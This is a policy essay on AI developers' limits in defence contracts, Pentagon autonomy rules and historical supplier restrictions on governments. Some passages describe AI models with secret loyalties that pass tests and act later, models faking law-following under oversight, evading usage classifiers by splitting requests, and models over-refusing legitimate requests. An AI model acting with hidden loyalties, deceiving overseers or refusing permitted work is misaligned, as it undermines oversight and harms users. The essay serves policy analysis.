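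The line between the categories is also blurred. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a specific formation of enemy tanks. A person selected that formation, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. But if the tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive, and the swarm then hunts for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets.

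Policy can also determine a weapon's category when its technology would fit more than one. The same article reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but that operators have had to approve each attack. Officers could presumably move the drone into another category by changing a procedure, with little or no new engineering, although they would need the senior review unless an exemption applied.

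Language models are more likely to work earlier in the process, reading intelligence and proposing targets for an officer to approve. The directive covers weapon systems and has little on this use. A House proposal would extend it to mission planning, which an analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". An officer who has a few seconds to review each of several hundred proposed targets is formally in the loop but may do little more than approve the model's choices.

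### A rule the Pentagon can rewrite

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, that version clarified the review process without imposing major new limits on development. Trump's June memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but by early December there was no clear public sign of a new text.

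Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use many more unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star headquarters is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its planners are seeking new powers from Congress, but their memo of 30 November says that if no legislation comes, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

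Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might hit their own troops. But those reasons are a weaker guide to how much human judgement the Pentagon will require once the weapons are reliable, and a developer with an "any lawful use" clause would be relying on the directive's requirement for human judgement.

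Congress can at least see changes to the directive, because since 2023 the law has required the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. The Secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a further provision on notification of waivers.

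The public sees much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it. A developer outside the programme would have the same difficulty finding out whether a weapon that used its model had been reviewed.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

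OpenAI reached its agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day of the break with Anthropic. It published the main wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

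The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The clause does not specify the protocols or who decides whether they are well established, so it is hard to see what a developer could enforce under it.

The next sentence bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control, so an autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's review would seem to be allowed. The clause would limit the model's use with nuclear weapons more, because the Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to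 keep a human in the loop for decisions to use them.

The same sentence covers OpenAI's third red line and has the same weakness. It bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions only where existing rules already require human approval.

A further sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. OpenAI argues that because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood, a later change would not loosen its limits. But that date is attached to the testing requirement, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

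The February text's surveillance terms require the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and related rules, all of which already bound the Pentagon. They also forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but an official could argue that a search with a stated purpose and a time limit is constrained, and that data anyone can buy is not private. The last sentence prohibits using the system for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws. The act has generally barred the army from police work since 1878.

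Astral Codex Ten concluded that these terms did not restrict the Pentagon beyond the law. The lawyer it consulted was also very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. They seem to be right about most of the February text. Courts often let a specific term prevail over a general one, which would help OpenAI with the dated reference to testing, but most of the other limits refer to law or policy without fixing a date.

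### The March amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on 2 March, after several days of criticism. It bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The amendment goes further than the law. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model to build the teacher's profile from bought records, it would probably break the contract even if every purchase was legal. So the claim that OpenAI's limits add nothing is out of date on surveillance. The Astral Codex Ten post does not discuss the amendment.

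The new wording still has weak points. A ban on intentional surveillance may not cover Americans whose messages an agency picks up while looking for foreigners. Because the sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", a government lawyer could also argue that it bans only what those laws already ban. That reading would leave the words about commercial data with almost no purpose, which courts try to avoid. An official might more plausibly call the work something other than surveillance, such as screening for threats to a base.

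OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This promise could matter more than the wording on surveillance, since those agencies do most of the Pentagon's electronic spying. But it does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published.

The amendment's date is awkward for the government because it is also the date of Michael's memo against Anthropic's terms for being stricter than the law. That same day, the Pentagon accepted a term from OpenAI that ruled out a lawful use. Officials could reply that OpenAI had first granted "all lawful purposes" and that they had no wish to do what the amendment forbade. But they could equally have said that they had no wish to do the mass surveillance that Anthropic banned.

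### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI's case depends less on these clauses than its critics' case does. It argues that a contractual ban does little if the developer cannot tell when the customer breaks it, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud and runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how the model is being used). The company says it can update the classifiers and verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and safety researchers are also involved.

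OpenAI's filters could prevent forbidden uses more effectively than a written ban, if they can recognise those uses. Some are easy to recognise, such as a request to list the political views of everyone in a town. The teacher's profile would be harder, because it could be built through separate requests, such as one to match two address lists and another to summarise some posts. Neither request shows where the records came from or what the agency will do with the result, so a classifier that judged requests separately might pass them all.

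OpenAI also says that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that would require "edge deployment", meaning a copy of the model on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. This is right in principle, but a weapon that depends on a distant data centre is useless when the enemy jams its radio link. Just Security notes that Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can work without a radio link. Cloud-only delivery therefore rules out some of the weapons for which armies most want autonomy, but it does not stop a model from choosing targets at a headquarters with a good connection.

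It is harder to say what the filters may block. If OpenAI sets them to stop only unlawful uses, they help enforce the law but add no limit of their own. If they also stop lawful uses that cross its red lines, they seem to conflict with the grant of "all lawful purposes". Astral Codex Ten argued that OpenAI's red lines could hold only if the filters blocked those lawful uses too, and found it strange that the company had not published the term that gave it this power.

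A filter that can block a lawful request during an operation would also bring OpenAI closer to an operational veto than Anthropic ever was. Anthropic's two bans were written promises, which a commander could break. Breaking a promise would not get a commander past a filter, and OpenAI can change the filter while the system is in use.

The June memorandum makes OpenAI's position less secure. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that service members depend on, or materially modify it, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If that phrase applies to the whole list, OpenAI could use filters that the Pentagon has approved, but would need its agreement before tightening them. If it applies only to modifications, a filter that blocks lawful work would be forbidden even with approval. As far as the law permits, agencies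 must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the contract as reported by The Information. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

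This wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes target selection. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and "appropriate" is undefined, which is also a problem in Directive 3000.09. On one reading, the contract allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody oversees it.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google responded to such criticism by saying it remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

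Much less is public about the other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted lawful-use terms similar to OpenAI's and Google's. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". They included Oracle, a start-up called Reflection, and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February. The announcement did not mention any limits set by the developers.

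| Terms | Would the limits survive a change of law? | Who decides whether there is a breach? | Who could see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two bans | Yes, since they do not depend on what the law permits | Either side can allege one; a court may have to settle it | The Pentagon; Anthropic could not see its prompts |
| OpenAI, February text | Only in part; most references to law and policy have no date | OpenAI says it could terminate; the published terms name no judge | The Pentagon, and OpenAI through its filters and cleared staff |
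| OpenAI, March amendment | Probably, for deliberate surveillance with bought data | The same | The same |
| Google, as reported | The wording is not tied to current law, but may not bind | Google cannot veto lawful operations | The Pentagon; Google's view of classified use is not public |
| xAI and others | No separate limits are public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's staff may be able to see a breach, but they could not tell the public about classified work. They could complain to an inspector general or to a congressional committee with the right clearances. OpenAI could also end the contract, but it would first have to be confident that its reading of the law was right and the Pentagon's lawyers were wrong. After seeing how the government treated Anthropic, it might decide not to challenge them.

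Even if a limit still holds after the law changes, the Pentagon may negotiate it away later. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's bans and then demanded their removal, and Astral Codex Ten asks what would prevent it from doing the same to OpenAI. OpenAI had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms it received, which would have made them harder to bargain away. Two months later Google signed weaker terms, so if OpenAI refuses a similar demand, the Pentagon now has another supplier that will adjust its safeguards on request.

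## The case for developers' limits as a check on state power

Where the law is thin, an "any lawful use" clause leaves officials to restrain themselves. Defenders of developers' limits point out that officials never used to be the only restraint, because a government that wanted to abuse its power also needed a great many people to help it. Their argument has six premises:

1. Large abuses of power have needed many people's cooperation.
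2. Some of those people refuse.
3. AI can replace them.
4. The law adapts too slowly to make up for the loss.
5. Developers' limits can restore part of the lost check.
6. Developers are fit to hold it.

Someone could accept that AI removes an old check on power and still think a software company is the wrong body to restore it.

### Why rulers have needed help

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and lawmakers voted to end martial law in under three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

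Surveillance has also required many people's help. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million.

A ruler who expects people to refuse an order may never give it. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argues that strongmen have to consider public opinion partly because soldiers come from the public and might arrest a strongman instead of obeying him.

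The number of helpers matters. Suppose an order needs k people, and each refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − r)ᵏ

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order, a group of fifty will all comply about 8% of the time, and a group of three about 86% of the time. Soldiers watch one another, so their choices are not independent. But a ruler who needs only three helpers can also pick the most loyal ones.

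Some serious abuses have needed very few people. The collection of Americans' phone records that President Bush authorised in 2001 took some of the NSA's staff, a few telephone companies and a handful of lawyers. The premise that abuses need many people's cooperation is strongest where they require force in the streets or people to listen to and read communications, and weak where computers could already carry them out in secret.

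### Who refuses, and what they refuse

In October 1956 an Israeli border police major ordered his men to shoot anyone found outside during a curfew in a group of Arab villages. Many villagers were at work and had not heard about the curfew. Officers in most of the villages found ways not to carry out the order, but in Kafr Qasim the officer in charge enforced it, and the police killed nearly 50 people.

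A refusal can also fail because the government finds someone else. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. China's leaders replaced him, and the troops went in.

Officials also sometimes refuse to obey governments that are doing nothing wrong, which is a worse problem for the argument. In March 1914, nearly 60 British cavalry officers at the Curragh, a camp in Ireland, said they would accept dismissal rather than help impose Irish Home Rule on Ulster. The elected House of Commons had already passed Home Rule twice. The war secretary promised the officers in writing that the government would not use the army to crush opposition to it, but the prime minister soon disowned the promise.

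The argument therefore needs a narrower premise, that some people refuse clearly illegal orders, which the officers at the Curragh had not received. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse such orders. The court that tried the Kafr Qasim police held that a soldier must disobey an order so plainly unlawful that a black flag seems to fly over it.

### When AI does the work

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that the need for human helpers restrains today's autocracies, because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Zvi, in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, notes that keeping people involved also allows someone who sees an illegal order to report it.

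*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to no one else. The leaders of an AI company could sell the army AI models with secret loyalties, which would pass the army's tests and act on those loyalties later. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

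No coup of this kind has happened, and these scenarios assume AI that is more capable than people at most things. The loss of accountability could begin much earlier, in ordinary government offices. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that obey their boss and follow the law only when breaking it would cause the boss trouble. Unlike a human subordinate, who may fear prison or have a conscience, an AI henchman would have no such reason to hesitate. It would also have nothing to gain from testifying, and its boss might be able to erase its memory.

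Their example is a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note, so that the pharmacy withholds the medicine that protects the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden personally, even if the law shields the state from lawsuits. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute allows claims only against a "person".

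On the other hand, AI could prove better than people at refusing orders. A developer can train a model to decline orders that a conscript would obey for fear of being shot. In Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on requests that would help an authoritarian. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google resisted many of the direct requests, while those from xAI and DeepSeek refused much less often. All five were very compliant when Hall gave them innocent-looking programming tasks, even though the code they were editing was plainly part of an authoritarian project.

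Hall's results suggest that officials could get around a model's refusals by splitting an abuse into routine tasks. Bureaucracies have long done the same with human staff, but clerks talk to one another and may work out the purpose of the whole scheme. Armies will also need people to arm and repair their drones for some time, and those people will keep some power to refuse, though a mechanic may not know whom a drone will follow.

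### Is the law too slow?

As an example of a legal gap, Amodei describes a government that records all conversations in public places, which he thinks would probably be constitutional. AI could then transcribe the recordings and estimate the loyalties of most citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he adds that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI may go from an amusing toy to a technology that changes the balance of power.

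Congress can act quickly when it wants to. It passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying much of the personal data for which they would otherwise need a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. When legislators disagree about a policy, they are not asking a company to decide it for them.

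Still, Congress gave the government new powers within weeks but took until 2015 to end the bulk collection of phone records. The law seems slow to restrict surveillance, even if it is not slow at everything, and that is enough to support the premise.

### How much a company's refusal restores

A developer's staff are outside the chain of command, so a president cannot order them to help as he can order soldiers. But their refusal is a much weaker check than soldiers' refusal, which AI removes. Soldiers can decide again with each new order, and they can see some of what they are doing. Anthropic agreed to its terms in advance and could not see how its model was used afterwards, so an official who ignored the terms would have met no resistance unless the model itself refused. The contract did add a written promise, which an official would have to break knowingly and a whistleblower could cite.

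A company can also give in to government pressure. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping its essential limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It kept its two bans despite Hegseth's threats, but a company with a different purpose might have given them up along with the rest.

Critics of Amodei's January essay doubted that commercial motives and restraint go together. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, some accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others pointed to its Pentagon contract. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats the commercial race "as an external force of nature", although leaders like him choose to join it. A company that believes it must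 keep up with its rivals will be tempted to relax any limit that drives customers away.

A limit on one's own government may help a foreign rival that accepts none. Amodei, who ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat, wants democracies to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

Under this rule, a ban on domestic mass surveillance weakens defense fairly little. Profiling ordinary citizens does not help defeat a foreign army, although it might occasionally help catch a spy. A ban on autonomous weapons weakens defense more, because a drone that needs a person's approval may be useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and propaganda "bright red lines", but he considers autonomous weapons a harder case, and in his later essay he would ban only their domestic use.

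Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had no exception for foreign wars. The company's argument about reliability will weaken as models improve, and the objection about rivals will then matter more.

### Unelected hands

Even if developers' limits worked well, they would give a few companies the power to check the state. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* argues that a sovereign state does not accept a contractor's restrictions on how it uses its constitutional authority over defence, whether "through contract or code". This is too strong as a description of what states do, since the Pentagon used Claude Gov under Anthropic's restrictions for months before it asked the company to remove them. The concentration of power is a better reason to worry. One soldier who refuses an order has a tiny share of the power to check the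 state, but if three or four companies make all the capable models, each chief executive has a very large share.

A defender can reply that the power to refuse is less dangerous than the power to act, because a company that declines to help with surveillance has not spied on anyone. This is usually right, but a refusal can help decide who rules. After the 2010 election in Ivory Coast, President Laurent Gbagbo would not leave office, although the electoral commission had declared his opponent the winner. In February 2011 several international banks, including Citibank, suspended business there, which made it harder for him to pay his soldiers and officials. Most governments agreed that he had lost, but if the result had been in real doubt, the banks would have been helping to choose the president. A developer whose models ran an army's communications could have the same effect much faster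 by withdrawing them.

A company's leaders might also use AI to gain power for themselves. Amodei lists AI companies as a threat, after China, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He notes that the companies have the models, the computing power and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they could try to manipulate. He suggests that they publicly commit, for example, not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

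Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go further and treat both company leaders and heads of state as possible coup plotters. They recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable systems among several groups, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier.

Developers are therefore not fit to hold the check on state power alone. Amodei comes close to accepting this when he writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". A developer might be fit to hold a small share of it if outsiders can see what the developer is doing and its customers can leave.

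### AI that follows the law

Law-following AI would leave less to developers' discretion. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, which carry out computer tasks independently, should obey their users only within the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare this limit on obedience to a soldier's duty to disobey some orders.

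Researchers call a model intent-aligned if it reliably does what its user wants. A value-aligned model also stays within ethical limits, which the developer usually chooses. A law-following model stays within legal limits instead. *Law-Following AI* argues that the law is a more legitimate source of limits because elected representatives make it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

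The article cites Google's Gemini as a warning about relying on a company's values. In early 2024, Gemini's image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races.

The authors care far more about preventing murder and breaches of the Constitution than jaywalking, and would let an agent take some legal risks. For sensitive government work, they want the law to require a test of whether an agent is law-following before anyone deploys it. Lawsuits afterwards are a weak deterrent because immunity rules protect the state and many of its officials.

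It is much less clear whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. The authors suggest that the agent could predict what a court would decide, but many questions about executive power never reach a court. They also leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject the President's interpretation of the law, which normally binds the executive branch. An agent that always accepted that interpretation would have gone along with Bush's collection of phone records. If an agent could reject that interpretation, the people who trained it would gain influence over constitutional disputes.

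Scholars raised further problems in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An overly cautious autonomous weapon might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. A model might also learn that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman.

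In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law for entities that have legal duties without being legal persons, but is more doubtful about the technology. A model could appear to follow the law during tests and then break it when oversight weakens.

Models can also defer to rules too readily. Lazar (2026) describes tests, covering 19 types of authority, in which users asked for help getting round rules that were deeply unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. Models routinely refused regardless of whether the rule was defensible, which Lazar calls "blind refusal". *Blind Refusal* (Philosophy of Computing, 2026) reports that a follow-up study found models were also too deferential when users wanted to evade authoritarian acts.

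The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a similar problem with political criticism. The board asked ten commercial models to write material critical of governments and leaders around the world. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about more permissive ones.

These tests show that a refusal can protect a regime from its critics, though none of them used a model built to O'Keefe and colleagues' design. A model that strictly followed the law in a dictatorship would be useful to the dictator, which O'Keefe and colleagues list among their unsolved problems.

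### Four designs and three orders

A developer can publish a fixed list of banned uses, as Anthropic did, or approve the customer's uses case by case. It can also train a model to refuse clearly illegal acts. A court or another body outside both the company and the agency can instead enforce the limit. Three imaginary orders help to compare these designs.

*Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical case of a plainly illegal order. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

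In an example of a lawful but abusive order, adapted from Amodei, a security agency tells a model to transcribe conversations recorded in public squares and list the people who seem most hostile to the government. Suppose government lawyers correctly say that the list falls within the Privacy Act's exception for law enforcement. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, from In Re Arkansas, gives a more extreme example: an order to place drones in every country and let them decide whether to attack its leader, which might not be clearly illegal.

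The urgent order follows a nerve gas attack on a railway station. The police expect another attack within hours, and a judge lets them search the phone locations and messages of all 40,000 people who passed through the station that day. The search is lawful, but it could look a lot like mass surveillance to a model or a distant executive.

| Design | Whom it constrains | Who can change it | Killing the candidate | Listing critics | Search after the gas attack |
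|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public list | Officials, through the contract | The developer, with the customer's agreement during a contract | Adds little to the law | Forbids it, but officials can break the contract | May forbid it by accident |
| Case-by-case approval | Officials, each time they ask | The developer's leaders, with each decision | Stops it only if the system will not run without approval | Depends on the company's leaders | Delays it |
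| Model trained to refuse clearly illegal acts | Everyone who uses the model | Anyone able to retrain the model | Stops it if the model recognises the act | Allows it | Should allow it, but may refuse by mistake |
| Outside body | Officials and the developer | The legislature | Stops it if the body finds out in time | Stops it only if the body may judge more than legality | Allows it if the body can act quickly |

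The trained model offers the candidate the best protection, because a president willing to commit murder will not be deterred by a contract or ask the developer for permission. But officials could tell the model that the bus is full of terrorists, or split the job among separate agents so that each part looks harmless. Copies of one model also share their training, so a deception that works on one will probably work on the rest. Fifty copies therefore provide much less protection than fifty people deciding independently.

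A model trained to refuse only illegal orders would still help an agency list its critics if doing so were legal. Its developer could also train it to refuse abusive orders, but then the model would be applying the company's values again. A public list of banned uses is better because voters can read it, and representatives who disagree with it can change the law or ask the agency to buy elsewhere. An outside body that could rule only on legality would do no better than the model. The secret FISA court, for instance, approved the collection of phone records for years.

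The gas attack shows how a badly designed limit could lead to deaths. A flat ban on mass surveillance might prohibit the search, so the list should include an exception for emergency searches approved by a judge. Case-by-case approval would leave the decision to an executive who may know nothing about the attack. A trained model would need a way to verify that the judge's order is not forged.

Review by an outside body need not delay urgent action. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance immediately and then has seven days to apply to the court. A similar rule would let the police begin an urgent search at once and have a judge review it afterwards.

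Case-by-case approval is the worst of the four designs because it gives a company's leaders the most power over lawful operations and protects citizens only as long as those leaders choose well. The trained model and the outside body could be combined. Amodei suggests making autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation by giving a court or legal review panel an "off switch", having developers train the weapons to recognise legitimate oversight, or both. But an off switch would be valuable to an enemy, so the panel would need protection comparable to that of nuclear launch codes.

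A developer cannot create such a body by itself. It can publish a short list of limits with emergency exceptions written in advance, and it can train its models to refuse plainly illegal orders. Neither step would do much to restrain the developer's own leaders, who could rewrite the list for the next contract and retrain the next model.

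## What happened when suppliers limited states' use of their products

Other suppliers had restricted government customers long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Some governments bought the same product from another supplier, some hid their purchases, and at least one kept relying on the original supplier because it had no alternative.

### Drugs for executions

American prisons provide the longest record. In 2010 nearly all executions in the United States were by lethal injection, and most began with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that only one American company, Hospira, produced. Hospira planned to move production to Italy, but Italian authorities wanted assurances that nobody would use the drug for capital punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demise of a death drug* (2011). Hospira could not give them, so it stopped making the drug in January 2011. Marris's *Death-Row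 Drug Dilemma* reports that Britain had meanwhile banned exports of the drug, which stopped a London company from supplying Arizona and California.

American voters had no say in these restrictions. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that international norms constrained American executions through the drug market, whether or not American courts recognised those norms.

States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative, for executions. In July 2011 its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began selling it only to buyers who promised not to pass it on to prisons. Other companies adopted similar controls. In May 2016 Pfizer also limited sales of its drugs to selected buyers who agreed not to resell them for executions, according to the ABA Journal's *Pfizer bans use of its drugs in executions through distribution controls*. Dyer (2016) reports in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* that all 25 approved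 makers of potential execution drugs had by then declared their opposition to that use.

Pfizer's ban on the use of its drugs in executions changed less than headlines suggested. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) pointed out that Pfizer had never been known to supply drugs for an execution, and that states were already buying execution drugs in secret.

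Drug makers could not disable a drug once a prison had it, so they relied on contracts and courts. In July 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution hours before it was due, after the drug company Alvogen complained that the state had obtained its sedative by deception. In a similar dispute in April 2017, the distributor McKesson said Arkansas prison officials had misled it into selling them a paralysing drug. A judge sided with McKesson, but the state's supreme court lifted the judge's order, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days.

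Legislatures mostly responded with secrecy. Between January 2011 and 2018, thirteen states passed laws hiding details of executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Behind the Curtain* (2018). Seventeen states carried out 246 lethal injections from January 2011 to August 2018, and all but one of those states withheld the source of the drugs. Many bought from compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order and are not covered by the big drugmakers' agreements. The federal government also kept its supplier secret when it executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021.

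Supporters of execution secrecy laws argue that the laws protect suppliers and medical staff, according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. Secrecy seems to have let South Carolina get around drugmakers' limits. The state executed nobody for 13 years after May 2011 because it had trouble getting lethal injection drugs. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, announced that September that it had obtained pentobarbital, and resumed executions a year later.

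In Ohio, drug makers had more leverage because they also supplied the state's hospitals and clinics. Governor Mike DeWine repeatedly postponed executions, saying that companies might stop selling Ohio medicines for its patients if the state used their drugs for executions. After an execution in July 2018, Ohio carried out no more through the end of 2025.

A few states also changed their methods. Alabama first used nitrogen gas in 2024 and had executed seven people with it by the end of 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2025). Louisiana used it once in 2025, and South Carolina executed three prisoners by firing squad that year. But 39 of the 47 executions in 2025 were by lethal injection, so secret supplies mattered much more than new methods.

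| Year | Executions | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | The modern peak |
| 2010 | 46 | Thiopental was running short |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer joined the other makers |
| 2021 | 11 | The pandemic disrupted executions |
| 2024 | 25 | Alabama began using nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | Florida carried out 19 |

Annual executions fell from 98 in 1999 to 11 in 2021, and 52 of that 87-execution drop came before the drug makers' bans. Juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, and the Los Angeles Times' *Executions in the U.S. in 2021 hit a three-decade low with 11* (2021) attributed part of the final drop to the pandemic. The bans clearly delayed executions in some states, but the national figures cannot show how many they prevented.

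The later rise in executions shows that the bans could do little to stop a determined governor who had a supply of the drugs. Florida carried out its record 20th execution of 2026 on 19 November. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) lists 153 executions nationally since the start of 2022, which implies about 39 in 2026 by that date.

The suppliers' limits had mixed results for democratic control. Legislatures could still keep or abolish the death penalty, but the states' response to the limits left voters knowing less about how their governments executed people. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit in November 2026 although a group of state lawmakers had asked for a pause over concerns about the drug supplier.

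The drug makers' bans may also have made some executions more painful, because states turned to less suitable drugs. The Death Penalty Information Center found that witnesses reported problems, such as gasping and clenched fists, in more than 60% of the 2017 executions that used the sedative midazolam. The center criticizes how states apply the death penalty, and witnesses cannot always tell what a prisoner feels. Still, a company that refuses to supply a cruel practice should consider what the state will use instead.

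### Facial recognition for police

In the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, three large technology companies limited police use of facial recognition. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its product, Rekognition. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law governing it.

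The companies had good reason to worry about mistakes. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests facial recognition software, reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones.

The companies enforced their limits mainly by not selling. Amazon could also have closed the accounts of police who broke its ban, but it would have had to identify them first. Andy Jassy, who then ran its cloud business, had said a few months earlier that the company did not know how many police departments used Rekognition.

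Police had many other suppliers. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using Rekognition, after being one of its best-known users. But most departments had never depended on any of the three companies. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying photographs from websites and social media, kept selling to police. Its chief executive told the BBC in March 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with it.

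The best-known wrongful arrest of the period also involved software from companies that did not join the ban. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a facial recognition search using programs from NEC and Rank One wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

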